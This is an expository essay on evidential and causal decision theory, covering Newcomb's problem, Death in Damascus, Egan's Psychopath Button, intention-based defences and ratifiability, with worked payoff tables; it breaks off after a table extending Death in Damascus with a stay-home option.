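# Hybrid evidential-causal decision theories and the stability of predicted choices

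## Choosing when someone has predicted your choice

Decision theory studies what a person ought to choose, given what she believes and wants. Its standard rule is to maximize expected value: for each option, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the products, and choose the option with the highest total. The rule does not specify which probabilities to use. This hardly matters for most choices, but it matters a great deal when someone has already predicted what the person will do and arranged the outcomes to fit the prediction, because her choice is then evidence about something she can no longer affect.

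Under evidential decision theory (EDT), which Richard Jeffrey set out in *The Logic of Decision* in 1965, one should choose the option that, if chosen, would be the best news. Under causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the option that one expects to bring about the best results, given present beliefs about what the choice cannot affect. Allan Gibbard, William Harper, David Lewis and Brian Skyrms developed CDT in the 1970s and early 1980s, and James Joyce gave it a book-length treatment in 1999. The two theories disagree about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. More than fifty years of debate have brought no consensus, according to the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*.

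### Newcomb's problem

An agent (whoever is choosing) faces two boxes. A clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Yesterday a predictor forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he forecast one-boxing, and otherwise he left it empty. The agent knows all this. She also knows that the predictor is 80% reliable, meaning that given either choice, the probability that he forecast that choice is 80%. She cares only about the money and values every dollar equally.

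The 80% version comes from Gallow's *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*. Nozick specified only "enormous confidence" in the predictor, and Schmidtz and Wright (2008) turned this into 90% in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*.

| | He forecast one-boxing | He forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Each column is a *state*, a way the world might be that the agent's choice does not cause. One of the two states already holds when she chooses, but she does not know which.

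The argument for taking both boxes compares her two options in each state, without using the states' probabilities. If the million is there, taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both gets her $1,000 instead of nothing. One option *dominates* another when it gives the better outcome in every state, so two-boxing dominates one-boxing.

The argument for taking one box is that people who do so win more on average. Of those who take one box, 80% get the million, so their average is $800,000. Of those who take both, 80% get $1,000 and 20% get $1,001,000, for an average of $201,000. For someone whose only aim is money, taking one box therefore seems clearly better.

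This gap arises even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis calculates that one-boxing has the higher expected winnings if the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. A predictor who is equally reliable about both choices only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time.

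The direction of the probability does matter. Schmidtz and Wright cite Isaac Levi's warning that "right 80% of the time" can mean two things. Suppose a predictor forecasts that 900 of 1,000 people will take both boxes, and 720 of them do. It forecasts that the other 100 will take one box, and 80 of them do. The probability of the choice given the forecast is then 80% for each kind of forecast. Yet 260 people took one box, and only 80 of them (31%) found the million. Newcomb's problem as stated above instead fixes the probability of the forecast given the choice, and all the calculations that follow depend on it.

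### Which probabilities belong in the sum

One-boxers answer the dominance argument by pointing to cases in which nobody would trust it. For example, a student might conclude that she shouldn't study for an exam because, whether she passes or fails, she would have had more fun without studying. The conclusion is silly, because studying makes her more likely to pass. In the textbook chapter's version, she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and 20% if she doesn't. If she studies, she values a pass at 1 and a failure at −8; if she doesn't, she values a pass at 5 and a failure at −2. Studying then has an expected value of 0.1 and not studying −0.6, although not studying is better whether she passes or fails.

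So dominance reasoning is reliable only when the states are independent of the options. Both camps accept this, but they disagree about which kind of independence is required.

For EDT it is independence in probability. The forecast fails that test, since the million is much more likely given one choice than given the other, and the agent must therefore weight each outcome by the probability of the state *given the act*:

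V(A) = Σ P(S | A) · v(A, S)

The sum runs over the states S. P(S | A) is the probability of S given that she does A, and v(A, S) is the value of doing A in S. This formula gives the 800,000 and the 201,000. Jeffrey saw no practical difference between preferring an act as a piece of news and preferring it as something to do, "for you make the news". Gallow quotes this phrase in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*.

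For CDT the independence that counts is causal. The agent's choice has no influence on the forecast, so the weights are the plain probabilities of the states:

U(A) = Σ P(S) · v(A, S)

The same weights now apply to both rows of the payoff table, so an option that is better in every state, such as two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, must rank higher.

Stalnaker gave the reason for dropping the condition in May 1972, in *Letter to David Lewis* (Stalnaker 1980). If P(S | A) is higher than P(S), the agent regards A as evidence for S, but she need not think that A helps to produce S. Where it doesn't, Stalnaker wrote, "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" for doing A, because she would be altering the evidence while knowing that the facts stay the same. Nozick made the same point with an example that Schmidtz and Wright retell. Joe's father is either Stu, who died of a heritable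 disease, or Tom, who did not. The disease is genetically linked to a taste for academic life. Joe would rather be an academic, but it occurs to him that if he goes into athletics, he is less likely to be Stu's son and so less likely to fall ill. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on that basis, and it is hard to disagree. One-boxers dispute whether Newcomb's problem is the same in every respect that matters.

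The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* compares several ways that causal theorists write their formula. Stalnaker used the probability of a conditional, "if she did A, then S would obtain". Gibbard and Harper built this into a full theory and distinguished *value* (V, how good the news is) from *utility* (U, how effective the act is). But the probabilities of such conditionals may not add up to one. If nobody tosses a coin, for example, it may be false that it would have landed heads and also false that it would have landed tails. Skyrms avoided the conditionals by separating the factors that the act may influence from those outside its influence, and averaging over the second group with plain probabilities. Lewis averaged over "dependency hypotheses", each a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does.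 Joyce shifted the probability of worlds in which the agent does not perform the act to nearby worlds in which she does. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, held that causal theorists share one idea and differ in emphasis and formulation. That is fair for Newcomb's problem, where the act and the forecast together fix the payoff, so every version reduces to the short formula above and favors taking two boxes.

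The requirement that the choice not cause the state is easy to overlook, but it can change which choice the payoff table favors. One could redraw the table with the columns "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or nothing, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither dominates. The columns have probabilities of 80% and 20% whichever choice the agent makes, so even plain probabilities would favor one-boxing. The causal theorist rejects these columns because, once the prediction has been made, the agent's own choice determines whether it is right, so "the predictor is right" is not a state in the required sense.

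The structure of Newcomb's problem also appears in more realistic cases. The textbook chapter describes two arrested partners whom the police question separately. If both confess, each gets five years; if both keep silent, each gets one; if only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets eight. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does. Suppose one of them is 80% confident that her partner, who thinks much as she does, will make the same choice she does. She can then expect 2.4 years if she keeps silent and 4 if she confesses, so EDT favors silence, while CDT still favors confession. Some defenders of EDT deny that the theories conflict in such cases, arguing that an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires learns nothing more from her act.

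### The taunt about the money

Lewis reports that one-boxers ask two-boxers why they ain't rich if they are so smart. The two-boxers reply that they never had the chance to be rich. Suppose there are 1,000 players, 500 of each kind. The box held $1 million for 400 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers, and was empty for the other 100 one-boxers and 400 two-boxers. In both groups, the two-boxers left with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. One-boxers do better on average only because more of them faced a full box. The textbook chapter compares this to air travel, where people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying the ticket isn't what made them rich.

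A one-boxer can accept all this arithmetic and still ask which group the agent would rather be in. The agent doesn't know what is in the box, but on her evidence it is full for four in five people who take one box and empty for four in five who take both.

Gibbard and Harper concluded from the taunt that if someone is good at predicting behavior and richly rewards the irrationality he predicts, irrational people will do well. Lewis, himself a two-boxer, argued that one-boxers don't have to accept even this. He imagined a predictor who announces that he will leave the million if and only if he predicts the choice that is irrational by the standard of EDT, whichever that is. If the agent believes him, that choice has the higher expected winnings and is therefore rational by the standard of EDT, so the story contradicts itself. A follower of EDT can therefore never expect, at the moment of choice,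 that the rational option will leave her poorer, and she can go on treating the two-boxers' poverty as a sign that they chose badly. Lewis called it a standoff. That seems right, because the taunt can only persuade people who already judge choices by what they are evidence for.

Two-boxers have an argument that does not depend on who gets rich. Suppose the agent has a friend who helped fill the boxes and can signal which choice would be better for her. The friend would signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. The agent knows this in advance, so she can follow the advice without seeing the signal and, the chapter adds, even if the friend doesn't exist. If she one-boxes, she goes against what she knows a better-informed friend would advise.

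Skyrms gave a related argument in which the predictor threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays him $100,000. Once she sees the contents, even EDT favors taking both boxes, since her choice then affects only whether she gets another $1,000. So if she refuses to pay, she will take both boxes, and she expects $201,000. If she pays and takes one box, she expects $800,000 less the fee, or $700,000. (This assumes that the predictor is as reliable about her final choice here as in the original game.) EDT thus favors paying a large sum to avoid learning the fact she most wants to know. Some followers of EDT will accept this, as they accept taking the dominated option, but it is still a real drawback. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a 2024 proof by Nielsen that only CDT respects the value of information.

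One reason to take one box does not depend on EDT. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no bearing on the contents, and one box if they could not rule out that it did. Let q be the agent's probability that her choice influences what is in the box, with the same 80% reliability. If it does, one-boxing gains her $599,000 on average; if it doesn't, one-boxing costs her $1,000. She should therefore take one box, even according to CDT, if q is greater than 1/600, or about 0.17%. The philosophical problem stipulates that the choice has no such influence, but some of the pull that people feel towards one-boxing may come from a small doubt about this, and that part of the pull would not be evidence for EDT.

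### The table of conditional values

A single quantity is enough to express both theories. Write EV(A | B) for the expected value of doing A, computed with the beliefs about states that the agent would have on learning that she chooses B:

EV(A | B) = Σ P(S | B) · v(A, S)

In EV(A | B), A and B may be different acts. For example, EV(one | two) is the value of the opaque box alone to someone who has just learned that she will take both boxes. She gives the million a probability of 20%, so EV(one | two) is 200,000. Adding the other box gives EV(two | two), which is 201,000. If she learns instead that she will take one box, she gives the million a probability of 80%, so EV(one | one) is 800,000 and EV(two | one) is 801,000.

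| Value of | given that she two-boxes | given that she one-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Taking both boxes | 201,000 | 801,000 |
| Taking one box | 200,000 | 800,000 |

EDT evaluates each act on the supposition that she performs it. It therefore compares EV(two | two) = 201,000 with EV(one | one) = 800,000 and does not use the other two entries.

CDT uses all four. It needs the plain probability of the million, and that depends on what the agent expects herself to do, because she knows that the predictor is good at his job. Her own probabilities for which option she will choose are her *act probabilities*. Let p be her probability of two-boxing. The probability of the million is then 0.2p + 0.8(1 − p), or 0.8 − 0.6p. Working out U with that figure comes to the same thing as averaging each row of the table by the act probabilities:

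U(two) = 201,000p + 801,000(1 − p) = 801,000 − 600,000p

U(one) = 200,000p + 800,000(1 − p) = 800,000 − 600,000p

If she is undecided, with p at one half, the values are 501,000 for taking both boxes and 500,000 for taking one. As she becomes surer that she will take both, they fall towards 201,000 and 200,000. Each value can change by as much as 600,000, but the difference between them is always exactly 1,000, so the advice stays the same. On a graph against p, the values are two parallel lines, with two-boxing on top. Gallow draws such a graph for a version with a $10,000 prize and a predictor who is only 51% reliable, and it shows clearly where CDT and EDT disagree. CDT compares the two lines at the agent's current p. EDT compares the lower line at its left end, where she is sure to take one box, with the upper line at its right end, where she is sure to take two.

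The lines are parallel because the clear box adds the same $1,000 whatever the predictor forecast. In some other decisions the lines cross, and the option CDT recommends then changes as the agent makes up her mind.

Levi held that someone who is still deciding what to do has no degree of belief about what she will do, and that evidential and causal decision theory both go wrong when they let her have one. Joyce answered that causal decision theory does not require such probabilities, but that a deliberating agent can have them. He conceded that they are difficult to measure, because the usual method is to see what bets a person will accept, and a bet on her own act may change how likely she is to perform it. This difficulty leaves open whether she has such probabilities. A person who leans towards one option does seem to have some idea of what she will probably do.

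On the standard definition of conditional probability, EDT also cannot compare the options at the ends of the graph, where the agent is already certain what she will do. If she is certain that she will take both boxes, the probability of the million given that she takes one is undefined, because calculating it means dividing by zero. Lewis answered that someone who is still deliberating is not yet certain.

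Gallow traces the dispute to two kinds of news that an act can give the agent. The first is about what the world has already provided, such as a full or an empty box, and he agrees with causal theorists that it should not count. The second is about how much good the act itself would do compared with the alternatives, and he thinks CDT is wrong to exclude this too. A hybrid theory is meant to disregard good news about what the agent cannot affect, as CDT does, while judging each option by what she would believe if she chose it, as EDT does.

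## Choices that undermine themselves

Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem may be sorry to find the opaque box empty, but she has no reason to wish she had taken only one. In some decisions, though, choosing an option gives the agent evidence that another would have been better. The option CDT ranks highest then depends on what she already expects to do.

### Death in Damascus

*Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated* (Solomon, 2025) retells the standard example, which comes from Gibbard and Harper. A traveler meets Death in the market at Damascus, and Death says they have an appointment tomorrow. Death writes the time and place of every appointment in a book weeks ahead, and the book is never wrong. The traveler can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and he will die if he is in the city named in the book. He can't change the entry, but whichever city he settles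 on, he then has reason to believe that the book names it.

In Gallow's version, Death sometimes makes mistakes. The agent must travel to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death is already waiting in the city he predicted she would choose. The probability that she meets him is 90% if she goes to Damascus but only 60% if she goes to Aleppo, because he tends to guess Damascus. She values survival at 10 and death at 0, and cares about nothing else.

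If she learns that she will go to Aleppo, she will think Death is 60% likely to be there. Aleppo is then worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 to her and Damascus 0.6 × 10 = 6. Repeating the calculation for the case where she learns that she will go to Damascus completes the table of conditional values.

| Value of | given that she goes to Aleppo | given that she goes to Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Going to Aleppo | 4 | 9 |
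| Going to Damascus | 6 | 1 |

EDT compares EV(Aleppo | Aleppo) = 4 with EV(Damascus | Damascus) = 1 and recommends Aleppo. CDT averages each row by the act probabilities. If a is her probability of going to Aleppo,

U(Aleppo) = 4a + 9(1 − a) = 9 − 5a

U(Damascus) = 6a + 1(1 − a) = 1 + 5a

The two lines, which were parallel in Newcomb's problem, cross here at a = 0.8, where each city is worth 5. An agent who starts out undecided, with a = 0.5, values Aleppo at 6.5 and Damascus at 3.5, so she leans towards Aleppo. Once she is more than 80% sure that she will go there, CDT recommends Damascus. If she changes her mind, a falls below 0.8 and CDT recommends Aleppo again.

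Gallow's main objection is that she could have seen this coming. She already knew that choosing Aleppo would be evidence that Death was there, yet under CDT, this evidence gives her a reason to reconsider when it arrives. He holds that a theory's advice should already take account of all the relevant information it can.

A causal theorist could answer that CDT did take account of the fact that going to Aleppo would be bad news about Aleppo. The 6.5 for Aleppo is the average of 4 and 9, and the 4 reflects that news. This is correct, but the 9 is what Aleppo would be worth to someone who is going to Damascus, who won't be in Aleppo to benefit. The less likely the agent thinks she is to go to Aleppo, the more weight the 9 gets and the better Aleppo looks, and it's hard to see why her doubts about going should count in favor of going.

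### Frustration and reinforcement

In *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, Hare and Hedden (2015) named two kinds of decision in which this happens. A choice between two options is *self-frustrating* if whichever option is chosen would be worse than the other, and *self-reinforcing* if whichever is chosen would be better. In terms of expected value, a decision between A and B is self-frustrating when EV(B | A) > EV(A | A) and EV(A | B) > EV(B | B), and self-reinforcing when both inequalities are reversed. Death in Damascus is self-frustrating, since 6 > 4 and 9 > 1. Newcomb's problem is neither, because two-boxing has the higher value in both columns.

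Such decisions don't need a predictor. Gallow imagines a time traveler who wants to save the library of Alexandria and knows that one of two Roman generals has orders to burn it. She can stop only one of them. History has a single, fixed course, and she knows from her books that the library burned. So if she stops the general on the left, the one on the right must have had the orders, and she should have stopped him instead. The reverse holds if she stops the general on the right.

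Gallow's self-reinforcing example replaces Death with a fairy godmother, who has left a cake worth 10 in the city where she predicted the agent would go. She is as reliable as Death. Given that the agent goes to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 6 and Damascus 4. Given that the agent goes to Damascus, Damascus is worth 9 and Aleppo 1. CDT recommends Aleppo if the agent is more than 80% sure of going there, and Damascus if the agent is less sure. EDT recommends Damascus in either case.

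Perhaps this is how it should be. If she leans strongly towards Aleppo, the godmother may have noticed, and the cake is probably there. Gallow accepts that an early leaning is sometimes evidence of where the cake is, but not always. An agent who follows EDT will end up in Damascus whatever she expected at first, so her early expectations are no evidence of the cake's location. Yet if she started out 85% sure that she would go to Aleppo, her decision to go to Damascus is irrational according to CDT. Once she has made that decision and updated her probabilities to reflect it, CDT requires her to go to Damascus.

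Hare and Hedden use the name Decision Dependence for the general feature that, in some cases, what a person ought to do at a certain time depends on what she believes she will do at that time. The "ought" here is subjective, or relative to her beliefs. In this sense, a guest who is offered delicious-looking hors d'oeuvres and has no idea that they carry botulism ought to eat them. Her beliefs about the food obviously matter, but it is much less obvious that her beliefs about whether she will eat it should matter too. Gallow cites Hare and Hedden for independent arguments against this feature of CDT.

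### Four meanings of stability

Philosophers who call for "stability" in these cases may be asking for any of four things.

| What is stable | What it requires | In the uneven Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| A theory | Its ranking of options does not depend on the act probabilities. | EDT always ranks Aleppo first. CDT's ranking changes at a = 0.8. |
| An option | It has the highest expected value on the supposition that she chooses it. Such an option is *ratifiable*. | Neither city qualifies. |
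| A state of deliberation | Further deliberation gives her no reason to change her act probabilities. This is a *deliberational equilibrium*. | The only one is a = 0.8. |
| A plan | She still follows it when the time comes. | If she plans today to go to Aleppo tomorrow, and this makes her more than 80% sure that she will, CDT will tell her tomorrow to go to Damascus. |

A theory can have one kind of stability without the others. EDT is a stable theory, but the city it recommends is not ratifiable. With the cake, both cities are ratifiable, but CDT's ranking of them still depends on the act probabilities. The deliberational equilibrium at a = 0.8 lasts only until the agent settles on a city, and neither city will look best once she has chosen it.

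The best-known complaint about CDT's instability is that it can withdraw permission for an option as soon as the agent chooses it. Gallow argues that no theory should do this, because such a permission isn't genuine. For example, CDT permits the time traveler who expects to stop the general on the right to stop the one on the left. But if she decides to do so, her choice is irrational by CDT's standards at the moment she makes it. In self-reinforcing decisions, CDT's prohibitions likewise lapse as soon as the agent violates them.

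Advice often changes with the evidence, and there is nothing wrong with that. If the forecast changes from rain to sun, it makes sense to stop recommending an umbrella. But in Death in Damascus, the evidence that overturns the advice comes from following it, whereas taking an umbrella is not evidence of sunshine.

The complaint supports a theory whose verdict doesn't depend on what the agent expects to do. Such a theory may recommend Aleppo and still recommend it once she has chosen it, even though she will then expect Damascus to have been safer. The complaint can't be that a rational option must always look best once the agent has chosen it, because neither city would pass that test and she has to go to one of them.

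### The Psychopath Button

In Death in Damascus, both options are bad and it isn't obvious what the agent should do. In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, Andy Egan (2005) looks for cases in which the answer is obvious and CDT gets it wrong. He describes himself as a convert to CDT and accepts the usual case against EDT, which he illustrates with Susan. She would like to smoke, and she knows that smoking and lung cancer are correlated only because a certain condition tends to cause both. EDT recommends that she not smoke, but CDT permits it because it holds her beliefs about the condition fixed across both options. Egan argues that holding beliefs fixed in this way gives the wrong answer in other cases.

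Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He thinks it would be much better to live in a world without them, but he would far rather live in a world with psychopaths than die. He is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Pressing it would be strong evidence that he is already a psychopath, though it wouldn't turn him into one.

Egan gives no payoffs for this case. Bales (2018), in *Intentions and instability*, gives some for a variant in which the button deactivates murderous androids and the agent, Lil, may be an android herself. Her death is worth −100 and deactivating the androids is worth 5. Applied to Paul's case, these payoffs make pressing worth −95 if he is a psychopath and 5 if he isn't, and refraining worth 0. Suppose that he is 95% likely to be a psychopath given that he presses, and 1% likely given that he refrains.

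| Value of | given that he presses | given that he refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing | −90 | 4 |
| Refraining | 0 | 0 |

The decision is self-frustrating, but the two possible losses are very unequal. If Paul presses, he expects to be 90 worse off than if he had refrained. If he refrains, he expects to miss out on 4. EDT recommends refraining, since 0 is more than −90. If r is his probability of pressing, the value of pressing under CDT is −90r + 4(1 − r), or 4 − 94r. This is positive when r is below about 4.3%, so CDT recommends pressing if Paul is nearly certain that he won't.

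Egan thinks this is plainly irrational. He says that in a choice between two options, it is irrational to choose the one you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome, unless an unlikely good outcome is good enough to be worth the risk. CDT's formula can recommend such an option because it evaluates pressing using the beliefs of someone who probably won't press.

Egan offers other cases with the same structure. In one, Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing −10, and not shooting 0. She has practiced and thinks she would probably hit, but she knows of a brain lesion that causes both murder attempts and bad aim, and that most people who shoot have it. Suppose she thinks her chance of hitting is 20% given that she shoots, and would have been 70% given that she doesn't. Shooting then has an expected value of −6 given that she shoots and 4 given that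 she doesn't, so CDT recommends it as long as she thinks she is less than 40% likely to shoot. Egan concedes that some people don't find shooting clearly irrational. But he needs only one counterexample, and he reports that nearly everyone agrees about the button case.

He also considers someone who learns from a reliable oracle that a rabid dog will bite them. It would be sensible to get vaccinated and wear thick clothes, but foolish to poison the neighbors' dogs to avoid the bite, no matter how likely that would seem to work if one ignored the prophecy.

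Egan had no theory to put in CDT's place, and said he wished he did.

### Does CDT really tell Paul to press?

CDT recommends pressing only to someone who is at least 95.7% sure that he won't. Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, asks how a rational person could be in that position. Suppose pressing is the rational choice, and Paul knows this and knows that he is rational. He then expects to press, so he can't be confident that he isn't a psychopath, and pressing no longer looks like a good idea. By CDT's standard, Paul can start out as Egan describes him only if he expects to act irrationally. Schwarz doubts that the norms for ideally rational agents apply straightforwardly to people who expect this of themselves. Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, likewise says that Egan misapplies CDT by making the agent choose before he has processed all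 his information.

These replies weaken the charge that CDT simply recommends pressing to Paul. They don't show that it simply recommends refraining, because once he has decided to refrain, pressing looks better by 4. They also don't cover someone who has never thought about decision theory and acts on impulse. Such a person can be almost sure he won't press, and CDT still evaluates his options.

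### The comparison with Newcomb's problem

Williamson (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths*, argues that philosophers have put too much weight on their untutored intuitions about the button, and that the other arguments against CDT in such cases are flawed. He says causal theorists can justify CDT's verdict with what they already accept about Newcomb's problem, and he uses a new case, the Two Button Defense, to show why following CDT is reasonable even here. *Smokers and psychos* also argues that if CDT is right about Newcomb's problem, it is right about Egan's cases.

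Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, which Schwarz discusses, gives an argument of this kind. Call the button in Paul's case A. Button B does the same thing but carries a small fee, and pressing it is no sign of being a psychopath. If the choice is between B and doing nothing, everyone agrees that Paul should press B. If he must press A or B, A is better whether or not he is a psychopath, since it saves him the fee. This choice is a Newcomb problem, and according to CDT he should press A. So A is better than B, and B is better than doing nothing. It seems to follow that A is better than doing nothing, which Egan called absurd.

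Schwarz replies that the value of pressing a button depends on what other options are available. He sets the value of A at −90 for a psychopath and 10 for anyone else, and the value of B at −91 and 9. When Paul has to choose between A and B, CDT leads him to expect that he will press A. He should then be confident that he is a psychopath, so A is worth about −90 to him. When he compares B with doing nothing, he is confident that he isn't a psychopath, so B is worth nearly 9. The two comparisons rest on different beliefs, so they can't be combined into a single ranking. This seems right. A does beat doing nothing, but only while Paul is confident that he isn't a psychopath.

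The comparison with Newcomb's problem helps Williamson in one way. Causal theorists already dismiss the objection that one-boxers tend to end up richer, so they can't reject pressing merely because people who press tend to end up worse off. But the dominance argument for two-boxing doesn't apply to pressing. Someone who takes both boxes still expects to have done better than by taking one. Pressing is better only if Paul isn't a psychopath, and if he presses, he expects to have done far worse than by refraining. One can therefore consistently take both boxes, accept Egan's principle and refuse to press. Williamson may be right that the button doesn't refute CDT for someone who already accepts its formula, but it still gives the rest of us a reason to doubt that the formula captures what was convincing about two-boxing.

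Solomon suggests that risk aversion may explain some of the intuition against pressing. He uses Lara Buchak's theory, in which a cautious agent starts from the worst outcome and gives reduced weight to the chance of doing better. In his examples the agent squares that chance. If Paul thinks he is 1% likely to be a psychopath, pressing is then worth −95 + 100 × 0.99², or about 3, which is still more than 0. Paul would stop favoring the button if that probability rose above about 2.5%, compared with 5% for someone neutral about risk. This much caution narrows the range in which CDT recommends pressing, but it doesn't remove the instability. Only a far more cautious agent would refrain even at 1%. Most people who find pressing absurd probably don't think their answer depends on how cautious Paul is.

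### Choosing an intention

Bales agrees with Egan that pressing is irrational, but he denies that CDT leads to it. He argues that decision theory evaluates intentions rather than acts. An agent may be mistaken about which acts she can carry out, and a theory meant to guide her can't recommend an act she doesn't know she can perform, or demand one she can't perform. She is much less likely to be mistaken about what she can decide, and on a natural view, deciding to do something is forming an intention to do it.

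Following Michael Bratman and Richard Holton, Bales treats an intention as a default that the agent will act on unless she reconsiders and revises it. If she reconsiders, she uses CDT to decide whether to revise it, but whether she reconsiders at all is a matter of habit. Under Bales's rule for good habits, which he calls Stakes, whether she should reconsider depends on how bad she thought, when she formed the intention, that abandoning it would be, compared with how bad she now thinks keeping it would be. She should reconsider if much more is at stake now, shouldn't if much less is, and may do either if the stakes are similar. Suppose a man resolves while sober not to drive home drunk, and after a few beers thinks the danger is exaggerated. He shouldn't reconsider, because he thought his life was at stake when he made the resolution and now sees only a minor inconvenience in keeping it.

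Suppose Lil starts out 99% sure that she is human. CDT values pressing at 4, so she forms the intention to press. On Bales's figures, she then becomes 99% sure that she is an android, so keeping the intention is worth −94 and revising it 0. Her life is now at stake, whereas before only the benefit of getting rid of the androids was, so she reconsiders and decides to refrain. This makes her confident again that she is human, and pressing looks slightly better. But that small gain is no reason to reopen a decision she made to save her life, so she refrains.

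Bales argues that CDT tells Lil to refrain from the start if she can foresee that she would give up an intention to press. She then knows that forming the intention would just lead her to refrain after some extra effort. If that effort has a value of −1, so does the intention to press, whether or not she is an android. Bales gives this argument in reply to the objection that CDT wastefully recommends an intention she will only have to give up.

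One could also object that a rational person shouldn't reconsider because of a change she foresaw. Bales answers with a boy who finds girls icky, learns that he will probably come to like them, and resolves never to date. A few years later he is attracted to girls. He should obviously reconsider, so high stakes can justify this even when the change was foreseen. To the objection that CDT itself should decide when to reconsider, Bales replies that habits are not choices and so fall outside the theory.

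The defense shows that someone can follow CDT and still not press the button, but it works only if they have time to reconsider. If a scanner triggered the button as soon as Lil formed the intention to press, she would have no chance to revise it, and CDT would still recommend forming it while she was confident that she was human. Bales himself accepts that Egan's objection succeeds if options are acts.

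The Stakes rule, not CDT, is also what stops Lil from going back and forth. The rule gives her life more weight than the small benefit of pressing, much as one might compare the 90 that Paul expects to lose by pressing with the 4 he expects to miss by refraining. It would favor Aleppo in the uneven Death in Damascus. Someone who has settled on Damascus expects to be 8 worse off than in Aleppo, while someone who has settled on Aleppo expects to be only 2 worse off than in Damascus. If 8 is substantially more than 2, she should reconsider a decision to go to Damascus, and once she has switched to Aleppo to gain 8, she shouldn't switch back to gain 2. CDT doesn't weigh the 8 against the 2, because it compares the options only at her current act probabilities.

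## Ratifiable options and mixed acts

One way to deal with choices that undermine themselves is to rule out beforehand any option that the agent would want to exchange for another as soon as she chose it. Jeffrey proposed this in 1983, in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. He called the options that remain *ratifiable*, and Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, turned his informal definition into a precise condition. An option A is ratifiable if

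EV(A | A) ≥ EV(B | A) for every available option B.

A passes the test if no other option has a higher value than A in the column of the table of conditional values where the agent does A.

Newcomb's problem had convinced Jeffrey that the option that would be the best news isn't always the one to choose, and he wanted a remedy that kept the rest of his theory. Sobel, in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, describes such remedies as conservative revisions, meant to give the causal theorist's answers while keeping to the spirit of EDT. In both columns of the Newcomb table, taking both boxes is worth 1,000 more than taking one. Only two-boxing is therefore ratifiable, so an agent who accepts only ratifiable options takes both boxes.

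Skyrms doubted that this did much to rescue evidential theory. To find that one-boxing is not ratifiable, the agent has to work out what two-boxing would be worth if she kept the beliefs of a one-boxer. She must therefore treat the prediction as a state outside her influence, which already relies on the causal theorist's distinction. With that distinction, she can calculate the causal value U directly.

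### What the test leaves open

By definition, a ratifiable option is one that CDT ranks highest once the agent updates on having chosen it. But more than one option may be ratifiable. In Skyrms's example, a nice demon who never errs rewards the agent for doing what he predicted, with 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. Both acts are ratifiable. EDT ranks the second higher throughout, but once the agent has settled on the first, CDT values the first at 1 and the second at 0. So the two theories can still rank the acts differently when she acts.

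In *Back to ratificationism?*, Schwarz describes two rules for choosing among ratifiable options. An agent could take the one with the highest causal value at her current act probabilities, or the one with the highest EV(A | A). In the case of the fairy godmother's cake, where both cities are ratifiable, an agent who is 85% sure of going to Aleppo goes there under the first rule. Under the second, she goes to Damascus whatever her act probabilities, because EV(A | A) is 9 for Damascus and 6 for Aleppo.

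In Death in Damascus neither city is ratifiable, so the agent needs a further rule. Egan considered a view he called lexical ratificationism, on which an agent never chooses an unratifiable option when a ratifiable one is available, and follows EDT when there is none. On this view, the agent should choose Aleppo in the uneven version of the case, and Paul should not press the psychopath button. Skyrms thought that an agent who sees no ratifiable option may as well take the one with the highest current causal value and put up with the regret, as Wlodek Rabinowicz had advised. Her choice then depends, as before, on the probabilities she assigns to her own acts.

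Causal theorists disagree about whether to require ratifiability. Weirich, in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, agrees with Harper that maximizing causal expected value means realizing a ratifiable option. Joyce does not require ratifiability and permits the traveler to go to either city.

One argument for the requirement comes from self-knowledge. Suppose an agent is about to receive some information, perhaps only the result of her own deliberation. She knows that she will then choose the option with the highest causal value, and which option that would be for each thing she might learn. Skyrms shows that she must be certain that she will choose a ratifiable option. If she would choose A, then A is the best option given each finding that would lead her to it, so it is also the best given only that one of those findings came up. Learning that she chooses A is equivalent to learning that one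 of them came up, so A is the best option given that she chooses it.

In Newcomb's problem, such an agent is certain from the start that she will take both boxes. No such agent can exist in Death in Damascus, because there is no ratifiable option for her to be certain of taking. So the argument supports ratifiability only when a ratifiable option is available. When none is, it shows that a rational agent can't be certain from the start which option she will take.

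### When the only ratifiable option is a poor one

Suppose the agent in the uneven Death in Damascus can also stay at home, which is worth 2 to her whatever Death predicted. Death always foresees whether she will travel. If he foresees that she won't, he posts a deputy so that both cities are deadly. Otherwise everything is as before.

| Value of | given that she goes to Aleppo | given that she goes to Damascus | given that she stays home |
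|---|---|---|---|
| Going to Aleppo | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Going to Damascus | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Staying home | 2 | 2 | 2 |

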